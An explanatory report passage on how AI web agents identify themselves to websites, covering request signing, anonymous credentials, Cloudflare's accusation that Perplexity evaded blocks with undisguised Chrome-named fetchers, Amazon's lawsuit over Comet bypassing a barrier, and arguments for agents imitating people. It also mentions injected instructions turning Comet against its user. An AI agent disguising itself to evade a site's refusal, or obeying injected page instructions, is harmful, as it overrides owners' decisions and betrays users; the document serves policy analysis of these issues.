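Signing a request also tells the agent nothing about the page it receives. The airline could check the signature and then send a page that no person would see. Meunier and Major list giving bots different content among the uses of their protocol, which makes sense for sites that offer agents a simplified text version. An attacker could use the protocol to send a hostile page to one company's real agents, with almost no risk of showing it to anyone else. As with a site that checks addresses, researchers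 could not expose the attack by imitating the agent, because they don't have its private key.

Meunier and Major add that a site can't infer anything from a missing signature. The visitor could be a person, an agent whose operator hasn't adopted the protocol, or a program built to avoid detection.

### Which agents sign

Most of the agents known to sign run in the cloud. The table shows the position in late 2026, or at the date given.

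| Agent or service | What it signs |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | Its web requests; OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, already did so in May 2025 |
| Google-Agent | Some of its requests, as an experiment |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Its browser traffic |
| Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Goose | Requests that Cloudflare recognised from August 2025 |
| Muse and Meta-WebIndexer (Meta) | A small number of requests, since about 12 October 2026 |

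Google still advises sites to rely on IP addresses and reverse DNS by default and to treat its signatures as a supplement. A site that admitted only signed requests from Google-Agent would turn away many genuine requests.

Muse, Meta's personal agent, browses and shops from Meta's servers, and until October it did not identify itself. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 31 October that Jérôme Segura, a researcher at DataDome, had noticed signatures on some of Muse's requests in DataDome's traffic data. Meta has not announced that it signs requests. Segura gave no figures, but wrote that so few requests were signed that sites still needed fingerprinting to recognise the rest.

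Meta's decision whether to sign Muse's requests could affect the share of signed visits more than any other company's. Southern (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* that Muse sent most of the AI agent requests HUMAN Security observed in one month. HUMAN's customers may not be typical of the web, but they could verify most of the agent visits they now see if Meta signed all of Muse's requests.

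Agents that run on the user's own machine are the largest gap. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for organisations that expect visits from agents, warns that an agent working in a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer. Wang and colleagues make a similar point and add that self-identification is voluntary, so malicious operators can leave it out.

Signing is harder when the agent runs on a user's machine. If a developer put the same private key in every copy of a browser extension, someone could extract it and sign as that developer. A separate key for each user would avoid this, but would give each user a permanent identifier that sites could track. The developer could instead keep the key on its own server and have the extension ask for a signature before each request. The developer would then learn every site the user's agent visits, and would need a way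 to tell its own extension from an impostor.

### Cloudflare's signed agents

Cloudflare created a category called signed agents on 28 August 2025. Lee's *The age of agents* gives three conditions: users rather than a single company generally direct the agent, the service it runs on signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and it complies with Cloudflare's policy. GPTBot works for OpenAI alone, so it belongs with the ordinary verified bots. The first signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Lee describes all four as services with remote browsers, although Goose can run on a user's own machine.

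The category lets a site owner admit or refuse all such agents with one rule. Signing doesn't make Cloudflare treat an agent as a person. Cloudflare's own remote browser product signs its requests but always gets a bot score of 1, the score for traffic most certain to be automated.

Cloudflare has since merged signed agents into its general classification of bots and agents. The setting for rules about signed agents requires an Enterprise plan with Bot Management, according to Cloudflare's documentation page *cf.bot_management.signed_agent*. A site without that plan can still check signatures on its own server, because the protocol is open and the keys are public, but it has to install and maintain the software.

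### The user behind a shared agent

Suppose 1,000 people use Muse to search for flights, and one of them uses it to try out stolen credit cards. Even if Muse signs every request, the airline can tell only that all 1,000 visits come from Meta. It can block Muse and lose the other 999 customers, or allow Muse and accept the fraud.

In Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (5 November 2026), Bryan Becker argues that a website should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a user who comes through an agent, just as if the user had visited directly. He lists 14 problems that agents cause for websites, from disputed purchases to articles that an agent reads without anyone seeing the ads. His argument covers agents that run on remote computers, and he discusses those on the user's own machine separately.

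Websites have been able to block all traffic from services such as VPNs and ask people to switch them off. Becker argues that this will stop working once agents make most of the visits. Becker's post gives no figure for current agent traffic and no date for that change, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic to sites on Cloudflare is automated, but that figure includes search crawlers and simple scripts as well as agents.

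In the meantime, Cloudflare offers its customers a Hashed User ID. A hash is a code derived from other data, such as an account name. The same name always gives the same code, but the code doesn't directly reveal the name. Cloudflare's servers generate these codes as they pass traffic to the site. *Follow the thread* (Cloudflare, 2026) presents them as a tool against account fraud. With them, the airline can block the one account with the stolen cards and continue to serve the other Muse users.

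The code distinguishes accounts at the airline, so it helps most when users log in. Someone who only reads fares may have no account to block, and a fraudster whose account is blocked can open another. The code also gives the airline no evidence that the account's owner asked the agent to buy anything. If Muse books the wrong flight, the code may show whose account the agent used, but not whether the user, Meta or a hostile page was responsible.

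Cloudflare wants an open standard that lets an agent prove both who operates it and whom it works for. It has announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take proposals to the IETF and other standards bodies. Rijo reports that Cloudflare did not name the members. The membership matters because companies such as Meta and OpenAI would have to send the new information with their agents' requests.

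Loosemore proposes that an agent carry a record of the user's permission, stating what the agent may do, up to what amount and until when. Before any important action, a website such as an airline's would check the operator's signature, then the permission, then the website's own limits. Because some agents will arrive without any of this evidence, Loosemore also recommends protections that don't depend on recognising them, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo the action.

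Cloudflare has a commercial interest in these proposals. It sells bot detection to websites and offers them tools to decide which agents get in and to charge for access. On 1 July 2025 it began accepting signatures in its verified bots programme and opened a trial that let sites charge crawlers for each page, which requires knowing who operates each crawler. Cloudflare also helped write the standard (Meunier works there and Major works at Google), and it sells remote browsers to agent developers. Its complaint that websites bear nearly all the costs of agents also suits its paying customers. The shared-agent problem is real, but a company without these products might have given more weight to users' privacy.

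### Credentials that don't reveal a name

An airline that wants to limit abuse may not need to know who a user is. It may only need proof that a trusted organisation has vouched for the user and limits how many visits each user can make. Anonymous credentials provide this proof. The best known is Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardised in 2024.

With Privacy Pass, an issuer signs a token without seeing it. The visitor later shows the signed token to a site, which can check the signature but can't tell whom the issuer gave it to. In one version, every result is the remainder after division by a public number *N*. The issuer publishes a number *e* and keeps a matching number *d* secret. Raising a number to the power *d* and then to the power *e* gives back the original number.

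1. The visitor picks a token *m* and a random number *r*, and sends the issuer *m* × *r*^*e*.
2. The issuer raises this to the power *d* and returns the result, which equals *m*^*d* × *r*.
3. The visitor divides by *r*, which leaves *m*^*d*, the issuer's signature on *m*.
4. The site raises the signature to the power *e* and checks that the result is *m*.

For example, take *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 33 at each step. A visitor with the token 5 picks *r* = 2, computes 5 × 2³ = 40, and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer computes 7⁷ and returns the remainder, 28. The visitor divides by 2 and shows the site the token 5 with the signature 14. The site computes 14³, gets a remainder of 5, and accepts the token. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and the site saw only 5 and 14. Because *r* was random, they can't link the two pairs even if they compare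 records. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and add further steps that prevent forgery.

An AI company could give each subscriber 20 such tokens a day, and the airline could ask for one per search. Someone trying to make thousands of searches would soon run out. The airline would record the tokens it had accepted so that nobody could use one twice, but it couldn't use them to tell which searches came from the same visitor.

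Simple tokens all look alike, so a site can't tell which later tokens come from a user who misbehaved. In October 2025, Cloudflare proposed more elaborate credentials that would let a site limit or block one user of an AI platform without identifying anyone. In one type of design, the visitor spends part of a credential and gets the remainder back as a new one. A site that detects abuse can withhold the remainder, which leaves the visitor with nothing to spend.

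An anonymous credential proves that an issuer vouched for someone, but users can sell or lend their credentials, and the issuer may have vouched carelessly. The credential also doesn't conceal who is visiting if the agent logs in to the user's account or sends a distinctive browser fingerprint.

### Tracking users

Web Bot Auth is designed to identify the operator, and how much that reveals about a user depends on how many people share the key. A site can learn little from the company's signature about which of OpenAI's many users is behind a visit. But if someone signs a personal agent's requests with a key on a personal domain, every site the agent visits can recognise that person. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that stand for a company or service rather than an individual, and to replace them regularly. Sites can still track an operator by its web address after the key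 changes, because the protocol keeps that address constant so that they can recognise the operator. Meunier and Major write that an agent that isn't meant to identify itself should not use the protocol.

Identifiers for users carry a greater risk. The airline already knows which account is logged in, so it learns little from a code for that account. But Cloudflare handles traffic for a large share of the web's sites. If a code depended only on the user's email address, it would be the same at every site where the user had an account, and anyone who held the codes could link those accounts. Making the code also depend on the site's domain would prevent this. Designers of any standard for telling sites whom an agent works for will face the same choice.

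### Who decides which agents get in

Agent Community, which has launched its own verification service, objects that Cloudflare's list of trusted signers is centralised and curated. It considers the list useful quality control for Cloudflare's customers but gatekeeping for the wider web. An agent with a valid signature still needs Cloudflare's approval to benefit from rules that admit trusted agents.

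Cloudflare tried to meet this objection in October 2025 by proposing a common format for lists of signing agents, so that anyone can publish a list and a site can choose whose to follow. Volunteers already maintain similar lists of bots' addresses and of AI crawlers to name in robots.txt. The format makes it easier to switch lists, but many site owners will probably keep their intermediary's default. In Chen and colleagues' survey, sites behind Cloudflare and Akamai accounted for 75% of refusals, so these two companies' defaults could decide much of what a new agent can reach.

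Anonymous credentials shift control over access from sites to issuers. According to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a system can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. The open web is decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can return under a new identity. Logging in through an account at a large company makes visitors accountable but not anonymous. A system that is both anonymous and accountable needs rules about which issuers sites should trust, and whoever sets those rules has power over everyone who needs a credential.

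In June 2026 Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft announced that they were developing PACT, a protocol to verify legitimate traffic without tracking users (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*). In the announcement, published by Pipeline, Bobby Holley, Mozilla's chief technology officer for Firefox, argued that automated traffic is already pushing sites towards paywalls, identity checks, CAPTCHAs and invasive tracking. An anonymous proof could be clearly better for people than those measures. Montti (2026) was more sceptical in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*, emphasising that the trust in question was trust "on Cloudflare's network".

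Cloudflare itself has warned that sites could start requiring such proofs from everyone. If the issuers were mainly phone and browser makers, people with old or unusual devices might be unable to get a credential. Many would be people whom bot detection already mistakes for programs, such as users of the lesser-known browsers that Cloudflare's checks blocked in 2025.

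## Disputes over agents that did not declare themselves

Web Bot Auth is voluntary, so a company can still send an agent to a website without declaring it. Cloudflare and Amazon have both accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine and makes the Comet browser, of doing this. In August 2025 Cloudflare said Perplexity was fetching pages under an ordinary browser's name after websites had blocked it. Three months later Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Comet's agent shopped in customers' accounts without identifying itself.

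### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Corral, Singhal and colleagues investigated complaints about Perplexity from some of Cloudflare's customers and described the investigation in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, a Cloudflare blog post dated 4 August 2025. The customers had barred Perplexity in robots.txt and set firewall rules against the two names it declares, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. The rules worked, but Perplexity could still tell its users what was on the customers' pages.

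Researchers bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed. Each had a robots.txt file that barred all bots and firewall rules that blocked Perplexity's declared bot names. The researchers then asked Perplexity about the sites, and it answered with details from the pages. When a site blocked the declared name, they saw requests from a visitor that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. These requests came from addresses outside Perplexity's published list and switched between addresses and networks.

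Corral and colleagues attributed 3 to 6 million undeclared requests a day to Perplexity, across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million under its declared name. If they are right, between a tenth and a quarter of Perplexity's requests were undeclared.

Perplexity denied the accusation. It said that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase, the remote browser service, for Perplexity's, and that Perplexity used Browserbase only occasionally. It also argued that a program that opens a page because a user has just asked about it is not a crawler.

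The test on the new domains is good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages from sites that had refused it. Hardly anyone knew the domains existed, so the details in its answers almost certainly came from a visit triggered by the question. Even if Browserbase made that visit for Perplexity, Perplexity still received a page the site had denied it.

The daily total is weaker evidence because it depends on a fingerprint that Cloudflare built with machine learning and hasn't published, so outsiders can't check how many of the requests came from Browserbase's other customers. The post also doesn't give the number of domains or questions in the test.

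The test also does not show that Perplexity was crawling, or collecting pages in advance. The researchers prompted the visits with questions, which fits an on-demand fetcher better, and companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to such fetchers. But the test sites had also blocked Perplexity by name, and a fetcher that comes back as Chrome gets around that block, which goes further than ignoring a request in robots.txt.

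ChatGPT behaved differently in the same test. ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped. When the researchers removed the rule and showed ChatGPT-User a block page instead, it stopped again, and no other visitor followed. This makes it less likely that the test would have implicated every AI assistant. However, the test took place in 2025, before OpenAI changed its documentation to say that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User.

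Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared traffic for customers who block AI crawlers. If Perplexity is still off the list, that could explain why one site's logs from October 2026 contained no verified visits from Perplexity-User.

Cloudflare had a stake in the dispute, as Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet* (2025) discusses. A month earlier, it had started a trial that let websites charge crawlers for access, a charge that crawlers could avoid by passing as people. Cloudflare's accusation is still consistent with Seiden and colleagues' later finding that many chatbots relied on automated visitors that identified themselves as ordinary browsers.

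### Amazon's complaint about Comet

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerns a browsing agent that runs on the user's own machine. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity, the dispute began with an earlier product. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. It agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had settled on terms.

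In August 2025, Amazon noticed that Comet's agent, the Assistant, was shopping in customers' accounts. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, and Perplexity refused. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Amazon also said it contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September. Kaba's letter followed on 31 October, and Amazon sued on 4 November.

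Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that the suit accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a person. In the letter, Kaba had complained that Perplexity disguised Comet as Google Chrome. Using Chrome's name is weak evidence of concealment by itself, because other Chromium-based agents do the same, even OpenAI's agent, which signs its requests. The update within a day of Amazon's barrier is stronger evidence, if Amazon's account is accurate. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, adds that Perplexity declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

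Amazon gave two main reasons for wanting to know when an agent was visiting. The first was that the agent might serve customers badly, for example by missing the best price or failing to add an item to a delivery already on its way. The second was security, since researchers had shown that injected instructions could make Comet act against its user. According to Mondaq, a legal publisher, Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising and upselling. Both could be true, since an agent that ignores advertisements costs Amazon money whether or not it is secure.

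### The injunction

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. In deciding whether to grant one, a judge considers who is likely to win but doesn't make a final ruling on the case. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had obtained.

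Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 ruling against a company that had kept using Facebook after Facebook blocked it and told it in writing to stop. Amazon had also blocked Comet and sent a letter. But Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the injunction before it was due to take effect on 17 March, so Comet could keep shopping on Amazon during the appeal.

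### Why the appeals court said the user has access

On 4 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges set the injunction aside. They held that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Their reasoning depends on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out from the opinion:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
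2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

The judges found that Perplexity does not communicate directly with Amazon's servers, because only the browser does. They also found that the Assistant is a tool of the user, who decides to shop on Amazon and directs it there, rather than one Perplexity uses to get in. Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the CFAA applies to people and organisations, and the judges held that software is neither, however advanced.

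They supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for civil suits. Under Amazon's reading, a customer who asked Comet to buy batteries might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity gain access. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. California's law defines access more broadly but still applies to whoever accesses the computer or causes the access.

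Amazon's best reply was that Perplexity's servers actively direct the Assistant inside the password-protected parts of the store. A user may ask for batteries and never know which pages the agent opened. The court accepted that the Assistant depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers as well as from the user, but didn't think this made Perplexity the one who gained entry. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, called the outcome legally and technically right. The judges drew much of their technical description from that brief, though they found it consistent with both companies' accounts.

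A fuller record could complicate the description. In the FP-Agent experiment, Perplexity's servers sent separate requests to the test site while Comet was working there. Those requests may have been unrelated to the task, but if the same thing happened on Amazon, Perplexity's servers would be contacting Amazon's directly.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", as quoted in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the district court, which appears to have made no further ruling by early December.

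### What remains open

The Ninth Circuit's ruling was the first by a federal appeals court on whether AI agents acting for users can legally access online platforms, as Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* points out. The judges limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws and to Comet's behaviour on Amazon.

| Question | Position after the appeal |
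|---|---|
| Did Perplexity access Amazon's computers, under federal or California hacking law? | Probably not, on the evidence so far |
| Could customers who use Comet on Amazon be liable under those laws? | Open |
| Do those customers breach Amazon's terms? | Open, but Amazon may regulate its users' access through its terms |
| Is Perplexity liable on other grounds, such as interfering with Amazon's contracts? | Open |
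| Does a company whose agent runs in the cloud access the sites it visits? | Open |

Amazon's contract gives it a clearer claim against its customers than against Perplexity. *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted before the appeal ruling that Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to the users who deploy an agent, not to the company that makes it. Amazon could enforce these rules by closing accounts, but it would lose those customers.

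The same analysis argued that an agent's failure to identify itself is at most a breach of those rules, and that the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that such a breach is not enough to support a hacking claim. That is a broad reading of *Van Buren*, because the Court left open whether contractual limits can determine if access is authorised. The Ninth Circuit didn't need to answer this, since it found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers at all. It is therefore still undecided whether hiding an agent's identity makes its access unauthorised.

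Other laws might apply directly to Perplexity. The law firm WSGR lists trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's property (here, Amazon's servers), and the federal ban on circumventing technical protections for copyrighted material. A 2007 case suggests that such claims can succeed. Law professor Eric Goldman discusses it in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories even though, as Goldman understands the facts, RMG supplied the software to ticket brokers, who ran it themselves to buy scarce tickets.

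Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much an agent's developer does for its users, and to treat the developer as the one responsible if it does too much, though no court has yet said how much that is. Courts will probably face this question with agents that run in the cloud, such as Google-Agent and Meta's Muse. These agents connect to websites from their companies' own computers, so the companies communicate directly with the sites, which Perplexity did not.

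WSGR advises developers to avoid such direct connections. The ruling may thus give developers a legal reason to run more agents on users' own machines, where websites have the most trouble recognising them.

### How businesses have responded

The ruling limits whom Amazon can sue under two hacking laws, but Amazon may still block agents by technical means, and it does. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Amazon banned Muse in September 2026, while Shopify, which provides software for online shops, welcomed it. Meta began to sign a few of Muse's requests about three weeks later, but it is unclear whether the ban contributed to that.

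Amazon and Shopify have different interests. Amazon sells advertising in its own store, and that advertising loses some of its value when an agent does the shopping. Shopify earns more when the shops on its platform sell more, whether a person or an agent places the order. Shoppers are also pressing retailers to admit agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported on 10 November that retailers were still divided at the start of the holiday season.

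Admitting an agent is not quite the same as admitting its user. Manic (2026), in *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways*, points out that an agent does things on a customer's behalf that the customer wouldn't do, and that three businesses each handled this differently in October alone. United Airlines' contract bans agents from buying tickets. The Ninth Circuit left Amazon free to make this kind of rule for its own users, but an airline can enforce it only if it can tell that an agent made the booking.

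Many smaller sites will adopt whatever their intermediary offers. In July 2026, Cloudflare gave customers, including those who pay nothing, separate controls for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents (*Your site, your rules*, 2026). It also announced that, for domains joining from 15 September, it would by default block agents and training crawlers on pages with advertisements but continue to allow search crawlers.

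The default, which a site's owner can change, protects publishers that depend on advertising revenue. It matters less to a shop whose product pages carry no ads.

### Whether the law requires an agent to identify itself

No general law appears to require an agent to tell a website that it is an agent. Laws on AI disclosure mostly protect people who might think they are dealing with another person. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers to ensure that people who interact directly with an AI system know it is AI, unless this is obvious. It also requires labels on some AI-generated content. A California law forbids using a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to influence a purchase or a vote.

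An agent that opens an airline's fares page and books a seat probably owes no disclosure under either law, because the airline's server is not a person. That could change if the agent wrote to the airline's staff about a refund, because an employee would then be reading its messages. The duty would be to inform the employee, and a sentence in the message could satisfy it without changing the User-Agent string.

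A website can create a duty to identify agents through its own terms, as Amazon did. Kaba's letter bases Perplexity's duty to identify Comet on Amazon's Conditions of Use. It cites no disclosure law, though Amazon had good reason to cite one if it applied. Terms bind only those who accept them. Amazon's customers do so when they open an account, but a site that anyone can read without logging in may struggle to show that an agent's user, let alone its developer, agreed to its terms.

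## Declaring or blending in: the trade-offs

No general law seems to require an agent to identify itself to a website, so its developer or user can usually decide how it presents itself, and developers have made different choices. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a review of public documentation for 30 AI agents, found seven that publish a stable User-Agent string and the network addresses a site would need to check it. Six used strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses. For 21 of the 30, the reviewers found no default practice of telling users or third parties that they were dealing with AI. The reviewers didn't test the agents, so some may do more to identify themselves than their documentation mentions.

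### Four choices compared

An agent that doesn't identify itself usually runs an ordinary browser and keeps the browser's own name. An agent can instead give a name that the site can't check, or support its name with a published address or a signature. It can also imitate a person by changing its fingerprint or behaviour. An agent blends in if it either doesn't identify itself or imitates a person.

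| | No identity | Name without proof | Verified identity | Imitating a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to pages | Good with a full browser; about a tenth of popular sites refuse simpler programs | 18% to 28% of popular sites refuse well-known AI names; 5.7% refuse an unknown bot | Good, in a test of one company's fetcher | Probably good until a site detects the agent |
| Exposure to agent-only attacks | Moderate: the attacker needs other evidence | High: the name is enough | High, and outsiders can't easily find the attack | Lowest, while the disguise holds |
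| Accountability | Weak: an address, or an account if the user logs in | Weak: anyone can use the name | Good for the operator, indirect for the user | Weakest: the evidence is misleading |
| User's privacy | Like that of a person browsing | Reveals the product | Reveals the operator, and the user too if the key is personal | Like that of a person browsing |
| Cost to other visitors | Some: sites check everyone more closely | Low, apart from the effects of forgery | Lowest, unless sites start to demand proof from everyone | Highest: sites make their checks on people stricter |

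The access figures come from live websites, but the row on attacks is based on reasoning because nobody has measured how often the same agent encounters hostile pages under each of the four choices.

### Why declare

One argument for declaring is that a site is entitled to set terms for its visitors. It pays for its servers, and it may want to charge agents, slow them down or keep them out of a forum meant for people. It can't do any of this without knowing which visitors are agents. Corral and colleagues take this view in Cloudflare's criticism of Perplexity. They say ChatGPT stopped when a site refused it, and present this as the right response to a site owner's wishes.

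*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called TomWikiAssist that began editing and writing Wikipedia articles in March 2026. Volunteers flagged it, it identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. One such agent does little harm, but hundreds could overwhelm the volunteers who review new articles.

Pattison and colleagues think the ban was legitimate, but they don't think a site may set whatever terms it likes. In their view, a person who is entitled to use a site should normally be able to send an agent, just as the person can choose a browser. A site could restrict agents to prevent concrete harms such as fraud or excessive load, and only by the least restrictive means that works. It could not do so to protect itself from competition, and perhaps not to protect its advertising revenue, since people may already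 use ad blockers. (Boulos works for Imbue, an AI company, which may have an interest in wider access for agents.)

They therefore ask agents to identify themselves, and sites to say which agents they restrict and why. At present, most refusals of on-demand fetchers come from sites whose robots.txt doesn't mention any restriction. An agent that declares itself today has no assurance that the site will use the information only in ways the site would defend publicly.

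Declaring can also help people trace harm. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare linking an agent to a person or company with putting a licence plate on a car. They also propose an identifier for each running copy of an agent. Suppose an agent tries stolen cards at an airline, a hotel and a shop. Each business sees only a few failed payments, but a shared identifier would show that one agent made them all. It could also connect an agent to any sub-agents it created for parts of a task. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that without this traceability, people must either confirm an agent's work step by step or risk abuse.

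A declared name alone isn't enough to trace an agent to the person responsible for it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical break-in where the logs show an agent that called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent". The name doesn't show that Anthropic ordered the intrusion, because the agent could have been working for someone else. A verified identity leads investigators to the operator, whose records may lead them to the user. Tracing is therefore a good reason to verify identities, but little reason to declare a name that nobody can check. It also depends on operators taking part, which malicious ones have no reason to do.

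The remaining argument for declaring is that agents that do so and behave well can earn easier access. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, write that Cloudflare now verifies bots that declare themselves honestly, and removes that status if they abuse the trust they have earned. Cloudflare also plans to let sites queue legitimate agents when traffic is heavy, instead of refusing them.

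Chan and colleagues hope for a similar effect from certificates that describe an agent's safeguards, because developers would compete to earn them. But a badly run scheme can attract the operators who most need to look respectable. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

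### What honesty costs

Sites may refuse an agent because it declares itself, but most of the measured refusals seem to be aimed at impostors. In Chen and colleagues' test, Anthropic's real fetcher received most of the pages that sites had refused to its imitator.

A rough calculation shows the scale. Out of 1,000 popular sites, about 177 would refuse a client that used Claude's name without proof. If the verified fetcher got through to 77% of those sites, which was its success rate on the refused pages, it would reach

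1,000 × 0.177 × 0.77 ≈ 136 of them.

Of the other 41, the fetcher would skip about 25 because of robots.txt or another opt-out, and about 4 would block it. The rest would fail for other reasons.

This calculation combines a share of sites (17.7%) with a share of pages (77%). A site counts as refusing if it refused any of up to three pages, and a site that served the fetcher one page might still refuse it another. The test also covered only 180 refused pages and one company's fetcher. Sampling error alone could move the estimate of 136 by about 11 in either direction.

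Chen and colleagues also tried the real fetcher on 60 pages that the imitator had received, and it missed three (5%). At that rate, it would lose about 41 of the 823 sites that served the imitator, reducing its net gain from 136 sites to about 95. This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three missed pages.

Declaring themselves therefore mostly disadvantages agents that can't prove who they are. Chen and colleagues conclude that declaring has few drawbacks for companies with their own address ranges and serious ones for everyone else, including people who build agents with open-source tools. They favour signed requests as the remedy.

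A declared identity also makes it easy for attackers to pick out agents, and proving that identity doesn't solve this. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use the identifiers they propose to target particular agents and their users. If a log of an agent's activity leaked, attackers could also learn which sites it often visits and plant injections there. Verification makes the problem worse in one respect, because researchers can't imitate a verified agent to find the hostile pages that attackers show it.

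How much this matters depends on how many sites would exploit it, which the PARALLAX survey of mostly popular sites does not establish. It also depends on what the agent can do. A false sentence in a summary usually does less harm than a hijacked agent that is logged in to the user's bank.

Declaring itself could make an agent safer, unless the site is the attacker. Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents, such as an interface built for programs. An agent that used one would avoid some of the places where a third party can hide instructions on a page designed for people, though instructions in ordinary text could still reach it. If malicious text began to spread from agent to agent, the site could close the agents' channel and stay open to people.

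### Why blend in

Zychlinski recommends that agents blend in with human visitors as a defence. An attacker who can't recognise agents has to show the hostile page to everyone or to no one, and if everyone receives it, people and security scanners can find it.

An agent that blends in is also more likely to see what its user would see. In SPLX's hiring test, an agent that used an ordinary browser's name would have read the same résumé as the recruiter. An unrecognised agent would not have seen the advertisements that TIME showed only to AI systems.

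Perplexity defends its agents by arguing that they act for people. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, it compares them to a human assistant.

A human assistant who looks up fares for an employer doesn't announce that to the airline, so there is some case for letting an agent withhold its identity too. The case is weaker for an agent that comes back under another name after the airline has refused it. An agent can also use a site much more heavily than a person would. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person would to answer the same question.

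Some researchers go further and want agents to act like people. In *Turing Test on Screen*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study agents that operate phone apps. They argue that platforms have a reason to block agents, or to set traps that make them click on ads, because platforms earn money from users' attention and agents skip the ads and go straight to the task. Their example is Doubao Mobile Assistant, a phone agent that worked across several apps. It triggered security measures in WeChat and other large apps, and many accounts were restricted. Zhu and colleagues want agents to keep working in such conditions, and they want to protect users' freedom to delegate.

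These motives make most sense where a platform blocks agents to protect its revenue. They are weaker where it blocks them to stop fraud, because a fraudster's agent would benefit just as much from looking human.

In *Moving past bots vs. humans*, Cloudflare argues that identification suits large platforms, which make many requests and benefit from predictable access. But it sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and a person who books them, and says both need anonymity. It wants such assistants to prove that they behave well without proving who they are.

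### Where disguise fails

An agent that hides its name may still be detectable from its behavior. Corral and colleagues reported that Cloudflare's paid detection system classified all the undeclared traffic they attributed to Perplexity as automated, and that none of it could pass Cloudflare's challenges. This is Cloudflare's account of its own product, and it can't include traffic the company failed to notice. But it fits the laboratory findings that agents type, scroll and point differently from people.

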